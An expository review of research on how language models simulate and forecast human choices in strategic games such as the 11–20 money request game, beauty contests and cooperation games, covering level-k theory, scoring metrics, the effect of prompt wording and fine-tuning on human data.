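# How Well Language Models Predict Human Strategic and Deceptive Behavior

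## What it means to predict a strategic or deceptive person

A large language model is a program that estimates which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing to produce a base model. Most then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters like. Since 2024, many have also trained what are called reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The writing used in the first stage is full of people haggling, scheming, lying and later explaining why they did it, so it is plausible that a model learns something from it about how people behave.

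Economists, psychologists and computer scientists now use language models in place of volunteers in experiments, or use them to predict what a rival or negotiating partner will do next. Strategic behavior is hard to predict because what a person does when bargaining or bluffing depends on what they expect someone else to do, and that other person is also guessing what they will do.

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduced a game that involves this mutual guessing and very little else. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, without knowing the other's request. Each gets the amount they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. Someone who expects a request of 20 should therefore ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Arad and Rubinstein gave the game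 to 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not yet studied game theory, paid them what they won, and had them write down their reasons afterwards.

### Playing, forecasting and fitting

Predicting these students with a language model could mean several things. One is to give the model the instruction sheet, record its request, and repeat this a few hundred times. The model is then a simulated player, and the researcher hopes the distribution of its requests resembles the students'.

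A model asked for a forecast is an observer, predicting what a student will request or what share of the class will request 17. It can also make forecasts about a specific person. In *BehaviorBench*, a set of tests for models in behavioral science, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide a subject's choices in earlier rounds of a game and ask for the next one. Researchers can also obtain a forecast without having the model write it out. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) stop the text where a real bargainer had to decide and read off the probabilities that the model assigns to "accept" and "reject" as the next word.

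Fitting means adjusting the model to records of human choices before using it to predict. Researchers do this by fine-tuning the model (training it further on those records) or by searching for instructions that make its output match them, as Manning and Horton (2026) did for the 11–20 game in *General Social Agents*. A fitted model can work as a simulated player or as a forecaster. But a close match to the data used for fitting is weak evidence that the model predicts well, and the useful test is on choices left out of the fitting.

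### What equilibrium requires and what the students did

The standard benchmark from game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, break it into two requirements, that players choose the best response to their beliefs about others and that those beliefs are correct.

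In the 11–20 game no single number meets both demands. If both players were sure to ask for 17, either would do better with 16, and the undercutting would continue until somebody went back to 20. So players in equilibrium have to mix. Write p(x) for the probability that the other player asks for x. A request of x then earns x + 20·p(x+1) on average. A request of 20 earns exactly 20, since nobody can ask for 21. Players will only mix between requests that pay the same, which gives

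x + 20·p(x+1) = 20, or p(x+1) = (20 − x)/20.

Putting in x = 19 gives p(20) = 5 percent. Going down one shekel at a time gives 10 percent on 19, 15 on 18, 20 on 17 and 25 on 16, for a total of 75 percent. The formula gives 30 percent on 15, but only 25 percent is left, so 15 gets that. A request of 14 then earns 14 + 5 = 19 shekels, less than the 20 available elsewhere, so nobody goes that low.

| Request | Level | Equilibrium (%) | Students (%) | Average earnings against the students (shekels) |
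|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20 | 32 | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25 | 6 | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 16.2 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 14.2 |
| 13 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 14.2 |
| 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 12.6 |
| 11 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 11.0 |

Among the students, 74 percent asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45 percent in equilibrium. Only 7 percent asked for 15 or 16, compared with half in equilibrium.

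Level-k theory is meant to explain results like this. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. The levels are easy to identify in the 11–20 game because 20 is the obvious request for a player who ignores the other, and each shekel below 20 is one more level. On that reading, 6 percent of the students stopped at level 0, 12 percent at level 1, 30 percent at level 2 and 32 percent at level 3.

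The fifth of the class who asked for 16 or less probably didn't reason more deeply than the others. Many of them described their choice as a guess, and only one presented 16 as the fourth step of an argument. Most students who asked for 17 to 19 described stepwise reasoning, including 77 percent of those who chose 17. Arad and Rubinstein's best-fitting model has levels 0 to 3 plus a 32 percent chance that a player picks at random. Choo and Kaplan (2014), in *Are Behaviours in the "11-20" Game Well Explained by the level-k Model?*, also found that level-k models with noisy best replies explained choices better than equilibrium-based alternatives.

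The written reasons matter here. *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times* argues that one person may reach a choice by long calculation and another because an irrelevant feature caught their eye, and that nobody can tell the two apart from the choices alone. Likewise, when a language model asks for 17, the number alone doesn't show how the model reached it.

A small rule change can alter how people play without altering the equilibrium. In what Arad and Rubinstein call the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. Nobody asks for 11 in equilibrium, so the equilibrium stays the same. But of the 72 students who played this version, 47 percent asked for 19, compared with 12 percent in the original game, and 10 percent asked for 17, compared with 32 percent. Presumably 20 now looked more attractive, so more students expected others to choose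 it and thought one step of undercutting was enough.

Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy model resembles level-k but makes a different assumption about players' beliefs. Level 0 chooses at random, and each higher-level player gives the best reply to a mixture of all the lower levels in their true proportions. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the share of players at level k is e^(−λ)·λ^k/k!, where the only parameter, λ, is the average number of thinking steps. Camerer and colleagues found that λ values between 1 and 2 explain results from nearly 100 games, and they suggested 1.5 as a default. Arad and Rubinstein estimated 2.36 for the students who played the 11–20 game.

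At that value, a level-4 player believes that levels 0 to 3 occur in proportions of about 12, 28, 33 and 26 percent. The level-2 players, who ask for 18, form the biggest group. Undercutting them by asking for 17 has an expected payoff of about 23.9 shekels, compared with about 21.5 for undercutting the level-3 players by asking for 16. The level-4 player therefore asks for 17, as a level-3 player does, whereas the plain level-k model predicts 16. This could explain why requests bunch at 17 and above. Arad and Rubinstein found no support for this explanation in what the students wrote, but they did not rule it out.

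Strategic behavior does not necessarily require theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend, and to use it. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) treats the two as closely related. A level-3 player could reason that the other player thinks that she thinks that he will ask for 20, and so choose 17. But Arad and Rubinstein point out that a player can get the same answer by starting at 20 and subtracting one three times. Reaching 17 therefore does not show that a person or a model has represented anybody's beliefs. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) offers some evidence that the two abilities are separate in models. Among the six models it covers, those with enhanced reasoning could solve for the equilibrium in analytically clear games but struggled when they had to infer what another player had in mind.

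### A strong player can be a poor likeness

The last column of the table shows what each request would have earned against these students. The best request is 17, which would have earned 23.0 shekels because 30 percent of the students asked for 18. But a player who always asks for 17 represents the class poorly, since two thirds of the students asked for something else. A player who made each request as often as the students did would average 20.3 shekels, and so would one who played the equilibrium mixture. A model can therefore do well at copying people, playing the equilibrium or winning against people while doing badly at the other two.

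Tests of language models support this. Huang and colleagues entered models in a beauty contest game, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is 0, but Camerer and colleagues report that groups of people typically average between 20 and 35 on a first try, so 0 is usually a losing choice. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, won 17 percent of its sessions against recorded human players, which tied it for the best of the 20 models. Centaur-70B, an open model that psychologists fine-tuned on records of human experiments, won 4 percent. Centaur did better than GPT-4.1 when the task was to reproduce how a population plays the first round of various games. Its choices were 16.9 points from the human distribution, compared with 27.5 for GPT-4.1.

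Better reasoning can also make a model less like people. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people across all 144 basic games in which two players have two options each. People stray further from the theoretically correct choice as the games become more complex (a correlation of −0.44), and conventional models do so to a similar degree. GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, plays the simplest games almost perfectly and declines far less as complexity rises (−0.18), so it is least like people in the hardest games.

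A model can become more skilled and more humanlike at the same time. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares models' judgments about games with people's judgments and with an estimate of the rational answer. Letting a non-reasoning model write out its thinking first brought its judgments closer to both.

A related problem is that a model asked for a forecast may answer with what a person ought to do rather than what the person will do. Shapira and colleagues compared base models with versions of the same models that were later trained to be helpful. In games of several rounds, where people reward, retaliate and bear grudges, the base model predicted human choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, the helpful version did better in 57 comparisons and the base model in 14. Human choices in those one-shot games were fairly close to equilibrium, so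 a bias toward the equilibrium answer did little harm and may have helped.

### Deception and bluffing

Players can't lie in the 11–20 game because they exchange no messages and have no secrets except the amount each requests. Deception means acting or speaking to cause a false belief in someone else for an advantage, and it requires one side to know something the other does not. A bluff is a narrower kind of deception in which a player presents a weak hidden position as a strong one, such as by betting heavily on a poor hand of cards.

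In one of the games in Shapira and colleagues' data, a seller learns whether a product is good or bad and sends the buyer a message, and the buyer then decides whether to pay a fixed price. The seller profits from every sale, whatever the quality. If they play only once, the buyer has no reason to believe the message, and in equilibrium the messages carry no information. Over 20 rounds, the seller can build a reputation, and honesty in one round may make the buyer more likely to believe a lie in a later one.

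Predicting when a seller will lie is a different skill from predicting when a buyer will believe a possible lie. The people in this dataset were all buyers, and language models played the sellers. A good score is therefore evidence that a model can predict human trust and suspicion, but not direct evidence that it can predict human lying.

### How to score a prediction

The basic score is the probability that a prediction gave to the choices people made. If a prediction gives a 15 percent chance that a student asks for 18, each student who asked for 18 contributes 0.15. The contributions are multiplied, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the typical probability per choice.

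Camerer and colleagues point out that when the probabilities of individual choices are multiplied, a single choice with a predicted probability of zero makes the whole product zero. This happens with the equilibrium prediction, which gives zero probability to requests for 11, 13 or 14, although 13 percent of the students made one of them. The cognitive hierarchy model avoids this because its level-0 players choose at random, which gives every option some probability. Manning and Horton remove the zeros from other predictions by keeping 80 percent of the prediction and spreading the remaining 20 percent evenly over all the options.

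Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a prediction is from the human data. If P(x) is the share of people who made choice x and Q(x) is the predicted share, the divergence is the sum over all choices of P(x)·ln[P(x)/Q(x)]. It is zero for a perfect match and infinite if the predicted share is zero for a choice that someone made. For a given set of human choices, it ranks predictions from best to worst in the same order as the average log-probability.

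Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinities. It takes the average of P and Q, measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from that average, and averages the two results. With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 to 0.69. Gao and colleagues used it to compare eight models with these 108 students. Most of the models requested 19 or 20.

Both divergences treat the choices as unordered labels, so predicting 11 for someone who asked for 17 is no worse than predicting 16. Huang and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the predicted choices would have to move to match the human ones.

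The table shows these scores for four predictions of the students' requests. The probability and Kullback–Leibler columns use Manning and Horton's smoothing for "everyone asks for 17" and for the equilibrium, and the other columns use the raw predictions. Arad and Rubinstein published whole percentages, so the last digits are approximate.

| Prediction | Average request | Typical probability per choice | Kullback–Leibler | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein (shekels) |
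|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone asks for 17 | 17.0 | 6.6% | 0.96 | 0.33 | 1.34 |
| All ten requests equally likely | 15.5 | 10.0% | 0.54 | 0.14 | 1.72 |
| Nash equilibrium | 16.8 | 11.1% | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| Levels 0–3 plus random play | 17.1 | 16.0% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Predicting that every student asks for 17 shekels does worse than blind guessing on three of the four scores, because it assigns no probability to the other requests, which two thirds of the students made. Yet the prediction is only 0.1 shekel below the students' average request of 17.1, so it would look like a near-perfect simulation in a study that reported only averages.

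The ranking also depends on the choice of score. Equilibrium does better than blind guessing on Kullback–Leibler divergence but worse on Jensen–Shannon divergence, because smoothing was applied only for the first. With smoothing applied for both, equilibrium's Jensen–Shannon divergence improves to 0.12, which is again better than blind guessing. The mixture in the last row scores well, but Arad and Rubinstein estimated it from these same students. It assigns a probability of 32 percent to 17, while only 10 percent of players in the cycle version asked for 17.

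Matching the spread of a population's choices is different from predicting one person's choice. A simulated player that drew its requests from exactly the right distribution would match a given student's request 22 percent of the time. A forecaster who said 17 for every student would be right 32 percent of the time, but would simulate the class much less accurately because the forecasts would have no spread.

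Huang and colleagues found the same split among 20 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, ranked first at predicting individuals, and its average predictions were the closest to the human average among the seven leading models they examined in detail. But its answers varied only about half as much as people's (53 percent of the human standard deviation). Centaur-70B reproduced 93 percent of the human variation and ranked second on distributions, but 18th on individuals. No model came near the limit set by human variability, which Huang and colleagues estimated by resampling the human data. For first-round play in games, that limit was 2.0 points on the Wasserstein measure, and the closest model was 16.3 points away.

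## Models playing one-shot games in place of people

Between February and April 2024, Gao and colleagues used eight models as simulated players in the 11–20 game: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and four of Meta's open Llama models. Each model played 1,000 times, always in a new session so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

The advanced models mostly asked for 20 or 19 shekels, whereas the most common request among Arad and Rubinstein's students was 17. GPT-3.5's requests, however, covered the whole range and varied more than the students' did. Every model's distribution differed from the human one by more than chance could plausibly explain.

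The models also reacted differently from the students to changes in the rules. In the cycle version, many more students asked for 19, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus kept their original answers and GPT-3.5 moved toward 12. Another version charges a flat three shekels for any request below 20, so asking for 12 risks no more than asking for 19. Students played this version much like the original, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed their requests markedly.

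When Gao and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices, some answers contained plain misunderstandings. Both Claude models explained their choices as if the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more. Claude 3 Opus also justified high requests as fairer to the other player. GPT-4 attributed its request for 19 to loss aversion, but its requests were no lower in the version with the flat charge, where loss aversion gives no reason to prefer 19.

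Misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, though. Kader and Lee had six models play the game 100 times each in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024, later updated with newer models). All six correctly answered questions about the rules and about the best reply to a given request, but only Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking matched the students' depth of reasoning. The others showed little beyond level 1, including two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. A player who knows that 18 is the best reply to 19 has reason to request 18 only if they expect the other player to request 19, and most of the models did not play as if they expected that.

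### A famous game and an obscure one

Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 game partly because models were less likely to have memorized it than older games. To check, they asked each model 100 times to reproduce the instructions of the 11–20 game and of the beauty contest. The models reproduced the beauty contest instructions correctly 75 to 100 percent of the time. Only Claude 3 Sonnet reproduced the 11–20 instructions, in 2.9 percent of its attempts.

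In the beauty contest, players pick a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to a fixed fraction of the average, usually two thirds, wins. Level-0 players pick at random and average 50. With a fraction of two thirds, a level-1 player picks 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15, and higher levels approach the equilibrium at 0.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) used five models from 2024 and 2025 to repeat 16 conditions from earlier human experiments, collecting 50 answers per model in each condition. The prompt described the opponents and told the model that it matched them in skills, knowledge and intelligence. The table shows average guesses in the two-thirds conditions for which a human average was available.

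| Players | People | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 students from various faculties | 36.7 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| 18 first-year economics students | 29.3 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| 18 people at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 first-year economics students | 35.6 | 21.7 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
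| 2 people at decision-making conferences | 21.7 | 13.9 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

The models nearly always guessed lower than people, and Alekseenko and colleagues describe them as more sophisticated for that reason, but a lower guess isn't necessarily closer to the winning number. The students in the first row guessed 36.7 on average, so the winning number was about 24.5. The two GPT-4o models came close to it, while Llama 4 Maverick guessed far too low. All five models sensibly guessed lower against conference audiences than against first-year students.

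The two-player game has a simpler solution, picking 0, which the models mostly missed. Suppose the guesses are a and b. Two thirds of their average is (a + b)/3, which is below the halfway point between them, (a + b)/2. The lower guess is therefore always closer, so a player who picks 0 can't lose. In the human experiment, only 10 percent of the students and 37 percent of the conference audience picked 0. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.9 when its opponent came from a conference but 18.7 when its opponent was a student, although 0 is equally safe against both.

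This may understate what the models could work out. The prompt put the model on the same level as its opponent, so a guess of 19 could be an imitation of a first-year student who overlooks the solution. Kader and Lee also tested the six models in a two-player beauty contest, where only o1-preview played almost exactly as a fully rational player would.

Models of roughly the same period reasoned less deeply than people in the obscure game and more deeply in the famous one. Memorization is an obvious explanation, and Kader and Lee found some support for it by changing the fraction to four thirds, so that deeper reasoning leads to guesses closer to 100. They measured depth as the average number of thinking steps in the cognitive hierarchy model. Their estimate for o1-preview fell from 4.4 steps in the standard game to 0.95 with four thirds, and for Claude 4 Sonnet it fell from 4.0 to 0. They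 suggest that the models had mostly seen versions in which the guesses go down. But people also did badly in the upward version, at 0.36 steps.

Another of their results is harder to explain by memorization, because it comes from a guessing game that researchers have studied much less and that probably appeared rarely in the training data. The two players have different multipliers and different ranges of permitted numbers, and each tries to guess their own multiplier times the other's guess. o1-preview averaged 2.8 steps of reasoning and people averaged 1.8, though the margins of error overlap.

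What a model has memorized also affects how closely it matches people. A model could reproduce the human spread of guesses in a beauty contest game without predicting anything, if it had memorized the results of earlier experiments. One that had memorized the textbook solution would guess lower than people do, as most of these models did. Success in a famous game is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict how people will play a new one.

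### The effect of wording

Small changes to the instructions can alter a model's answers even when the game stays the same. Gao and colleagues translated the 11–20 game into Chinese, Spanish and German. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English, while GPT-3.5 concentrated more on intermediate requests. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was a "rational" or a "human" player also narrowed its answers to depths of reasoning that are rare among people.

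Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote their beauty contest prompt with synonyms and reran all 16 conditions. The broad pattern held, but individual models' averages changed considerably. With 18 students as opponents, GPT-4o mini's average rose from 22.2 to 33.5, close to the human average of 36.7, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 14.9 to 7.5. A researcher who had tested only GPT-4o mini with the second wording might have concluded that it was a fair substitute for students.

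Rewording can also help researchers detect memorization. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes prompts that present the beauty contest as a forecast of stock market sentiment or of a new show's ratings but keep the usual winning rule. A model that has only memorized the textbook version should play the reworded ones differently.

### Model size and the spread of choices

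Many researchers have concluded that more capable models are less humanlike because they reason closer to equilibrium. Alekseenko and colleagues tested this with Llama models of five sizes, measured in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the game with 18 students, where people averaged 36.7, the models averaged:

| Parameters (billions) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 70 | 405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
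| Average guess | 53.0 | 38.7 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 17.7 |

The largest model's average guess was the furthest from the human average, as the claim predicts, but the smallest model's was nearly as far away on the other side, close to what random guessing would give. As models become more capable, their average guess seems to move toward the human average and then past it. A model can also come close to that average without reasoning like a person, since a mixture of random and low guesses would produce a similar result.

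*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) looked at the spread of guesses as well as the average. Teo tested six of Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and varied settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. People's guesses cluster between about 22 and 33, with a smaller cluster around 50 and above. Each model put most of its guesses on one or two numbers. Raising the temperature scattered the guesses around those numbers but did not produce the human mixture of shallow and deep reasoners.

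The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 almost every time, at every temperature. On the usual scale, that falls between level 0 and level 1, which is shallower than most people. But 44.44 is also 100 multiplied by two thirds twice. No winning number can be above 66.7, and if everybody realizes that, none can be above 44.4. The model may have taken two steps down from the top of the range, whereas the usual scale counts steps from the middle. If so, the scale underrates the model.

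Newer models have the same trouble with spread, as Huang and colleagues' 2026 tests showed.

Teo's other experiment was a ten-round public goods game, so it goes beyond one-shot play. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gains from contributions, but the contributor loses 0.6 tokens on each one. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then cut back. In Teo's Swiss comparison data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round on average.

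Yet the largest model's individual reactions resembled people's. When Teo told it what the others had contributed on average, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token of theirs, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally. Teo concludes that the models pick a level of cooperation suited to the type of game and don't revise it as play goes on. The makeup of the groups may also have mattered. Human groups usually include some free riders, and the others cut back in response, but a group of four copies of one model may not have had any.

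These results come from a single family of models from 2024, and evidence from newer models is less consistent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, mostly repeated. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot versions, though the comparison is only rough.

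Which company made a model explained more of this variation than the model's size or reasoning ability did. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70 percent of the time and its small ones about 40 percent, while the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent to 1.5 percent over successive generations. The claim that capability makes models less humanlike therefore doesn't hold as a general rule for cooperation, though it has reasonable support in games like the beauty contest, where more steps of reasoning lead toward a single equilibrium.

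### A close match across 121 games

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) has the best result for simulated players in one-shot games. Its human data came from more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival in 2014, who played two-player games for lottery tickets. Each player cooperated or defected. If both cooperated, each earned 10 points, and if both defected, each earned 5. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned S points and the defector T. S ranged from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15, which made 121 different games.

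The values of T and S determine the type of game. When T is above 10 and S is below 5, it is a prisoner's dilemma. When T is below 10 and S is above 5, it is a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. When both are below these thresholds, it is a stag hunt, in which players do best to match each other. When both are above them, it is a snowdrift game, in which players do best to choose differently.

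Cera Palatsi and colleagues had three small open models play every game 20 times, without personas or examples of human choices. They compared the models' cooperation rate in each game with the human rate.

| Player | Average cooperation | Average squared difference from people | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.402 | 0.031 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.568 | 0.065 | 0.79 |
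| Mistral 7B | 0.722 | 0.091 | 0.70 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.096 | 0.78 |

Llama cooperated less than people overall, but its pattern of cooperation across games was the closest to theirs. The equilibrium has nearly the same average cooperation rate as people but the largest squared difference from their choices, so comparing averages alone would have wrongly ranked it as the best match. Qwen's choices were closer to the equilibrium (a correlation of 0.93) than to people's choices.

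### Did the filtering produce the match?

Llama's raw answers looked nothing like this. Cera Palatsi and colleagues reached the final result in four stages:

1. They asked for a one-word choice, and Llama's cooperation was almost random.
2. They asked for a long answer and had Qwen extract the choice from it. Llama began to cooperate more in harmony games.
3. They told the model to group the four outcomes by its own choice and compare the payoffs step by step. Cooperation now rose where S was at least as large as T and fell where T was above 10.
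4. They had Qwen reject answers with faulty arithmetic or logic, and the model played again until an answer passed. For games where it kept failing, they switched the check off, which let through at most a quarter of the answers in any one game.

The researchers tried several versions of the prompts for stages 3 and 4 and kept the ones that produced the most cooperation in the 21 of 121 games where S is at least as large as T. They reasoned that cooperation is the only sensible choice there. But the festival visitors also cooperated distinctly more in these games than in the others, so the selection helped to produce the most visible feature of the human pattern in the model results.

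Other details suggest that the filtering did not simply steer the model toward the human data. The prompt for the logic check gave three examples of good reasoning in which the player chose the option that earns more points whatever the other player does. If those examples had an effect, they probably pushed the answers toward game theory. The instructions also stressed that only a player's own points mattered, because the models had been defecting just to beat the other player. Yet in the festival experiment, researchers classed 30 percent of the visitors as "envious", meaning that they tried to come out ahead of the other player. Mistral and Qwen also went through the same four stages but did not end up as close to people as Llama did.

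The filtering probably explains some of the match, but not all of it. Cera Palatsi and colleagues also chose Llama as their main model because it resembled people most, and the best of three models on one dataset will tend to look better there than on new data. They have published Llama's predictions for 320 games outside the original range and preregistered the design of a human experiment to test them. The results of that experiment would be much stronger evidence than the existing match.

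### Do models retrieve the textbook answer?

In a separate paper, Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes a general reason why models and people play differently. People can't carry out all the calculations that game theory requires, so they use shortcuts, and their choices depart from the theoretical answer in systematic ways. Teo writes this as

human choice = strategic answer + δ, and model choice = strategic answer,

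where δ is the deviation that comes from limited human computation. A language model has read the solutions to well-known games and can retrieve them, so it never meets the limit that produces δ. In an unfamiliar game the model has to compute, and Teo predicts that it will then deviate too, but in a different pattern from people.

If this is right, a simulation can fail for two reasons that need different remedies. Better training may help a model that can't find the strategic answer, but making a model more capable won't make it more humanlike if it already finds that answer when people don't. Teo also argues that telling a model to act fair or loss-averse only makes it retrieve examples of people behaving that way. Teo accepts that reasoning models compute, but points out that they are limited by computing budget and text length, while people are limited by memory, emotion and time pressure.

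The 11–20 game broadly fits this account. Models couldn't recite it, and their departures from equilibrium differed from people's. Most models clustered at 19 and 20, while the students clustered at 17 and 18. But the account could explain almost any result if researchers decide which games were familiar after seeing the results. Teo recognizes this problem and asks researchers to confirm that a game is absent from public training data before they test a model on it.

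The beauty contest is harder to explain. The models that Gao and colleagues tested could reproduce its rules, and its textbook answer is 0, yet most of the models in Alekseenko and colleagues' study guessed between 14 and 26 against students. Teo accepts a level-k answer as the strategic one where equilibrium is an implausible description of behavior. A guess of 22 then counts as a textbook answer, but so does 33, which is also a typical human guess, so the theory no longer clearly predicts how models and people should differ.

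Some models also reason less deeply than people in this famous game. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports agents that reason at levels 0 to 1, below human participants, and the smallest Llama models guessed higher than people. Teo can argue that these models are too weak to find the answer. That is plausible for a model with one billion parameters, but the theory would then apply only to models that have shown they can solve the game.

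Results on cooperation are the most serious difficulty for the idea that models simply retrieve the textbook answer. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that answer is to defect, so a model that retrieved it would cooperate less than people do. But in an experiment by Brookins and DeBacker, listed in Teo's own table of earlier studies, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people.

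Models may instead have a δ of their own that comes partly from training them to be helpful and fair. In Teo's experiments with Qwen, the versions trained to follow instructions contributed more in the first round of the public goods game than the base models did, which is some evidence for this. Claude 3 Opus's appeal to fairness in the 11–20 game also fits, although a model's explanation is weak evidence about why it made a choice. Retrieval could still explain much of the low guessing in beauty contests.

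### What simulated play leaves open

A thousand sessions with one model measure precisely how that model answers that prompt, and they don't capture the differences between people that a thousand participants would show. Cera Palatsi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing only the rate of cooperation in each game. But the festival visitors included people who nearly always cooperated and people who cooperated only when they couldn't end up with less than the other player, so a model could match the group's average without behaving like anyone in it.

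Whether a model is more sophisticated than people also depends on which people took part. In the 18-player beauty contests, the averages for different groups of people ranged from 19.0 to 36.7. GPT-4o's average of 22.0 was much lower than that of the students it was meant to represent, but higher than that of a game theory audience.

A model's choice also doesn't show what it predicted others would do. A request for 19 shekels could come from predicting that the other player will request 20, from caution, or from a sense of fairness. The students played for money and the models didn't, so even a correct prediction could lead to a different request. A model that plays differently from the students may therefore still be able to predict what they do.

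A good match with people in one game is also weak evidence that a model will match them in another. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to people across the 121 cooperation games. But when Alekseenko and colleagues had a Llama model of the same size play a beauty contest, in which the target was half the average guess and so could not exceed 50, the model guessed 61 on average.

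## Models guided by theory or trained on human choices

Researchers can make a simulated player more humanlike by changing the instructions given before the game, such as a description of the person to imitate, or by fine-tuning the model, which adjusts its parameters. Gao and colleagues tried both on the 11–20 game, where unguided models mostly ask for 19 or 20.

Most changes to the instructions didn't help. Asking for step-by-step thinking barely affected the larger models. Gao and colleagues also collected answers and personal details, including age, income and religion, from 143 people in the United States and gave the models matching personas, but the models' requests became no more varied. When shown three sample answers, the models mostly copied them. Their requests clustered at the bottom of the range after samples of 11, 12 and 13, and at the top after samples of 18, 19 and 20.

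Fine-tuning worked in one study. Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the choices and written reasons of Arad and Rubinstein's students, and its requests became statistically indistinguishable from the students'. But the model had been trained on those same students' choices, and Gao and colleagues had no evidence that it would do as well in another game. It may have overfitted, which means learning peculiarities of one dataset that don't carry over to others.

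Researchers usually guard against overfitting by fitting a model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Manning and Horton argue that this isn't enough when the goal is to predict behavior in a new game. Suppose people dividing $20 with a stranger all give away between $6 and $9. A model with the instruction "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" will predict the held-out data as well as the data used for fitting, but it is useless if the next game has only $5 to divide. The instruction "You are self-interested but fair" could work in both games, but only a test on a different game can show the difference between the two instructions.

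### Building agents from level-k theory

Manning and Horton followed this reasoning in *General Social Agents*, using GPT-4o throughout. Without guidance, the model asked for 19 shekels in 87 percent of 1,000 plays of the 11–20 game. They wrote ten candidate instructions, most of which named a range of reasoning levels, and added a short explanation of what a level is. GPT-4o played the game 100 times under each instruction, writing out some reasoning before it chose.

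They then looked for the mixture of instructions whose combined answers came closest to those of the 108 students. If P is the students' distribution and Q(i) is the distribution of answers under instruction i, the task is to find weights w(i) that

minimize the distance between P and Σ w(i)·Q(i), with every w(i) ≥ 0 and Σ w(i) = 1.

Five of the ten instructions received some weight:

| Instruction | Share of agents (%) |
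|---|---|
| Vary between levels 1, 2 and 3 | 46.9 |
| Vary between levels 0 and 5 | 33.9 |
| Pick randomly among the lower numbers, believing this is the best way to win | 11.4 |
| Level 0: take the most guaranteed money | 6.5 |
| Vary between levels 0 and 4 | 1.3 |

An instruction to be "Homo Economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, received none. The third instruction in the table looks more like an ad hoc addition than a theory. It covers the students who asked for very low amounts, and it makes the most sense in a game that rewards undercutting.

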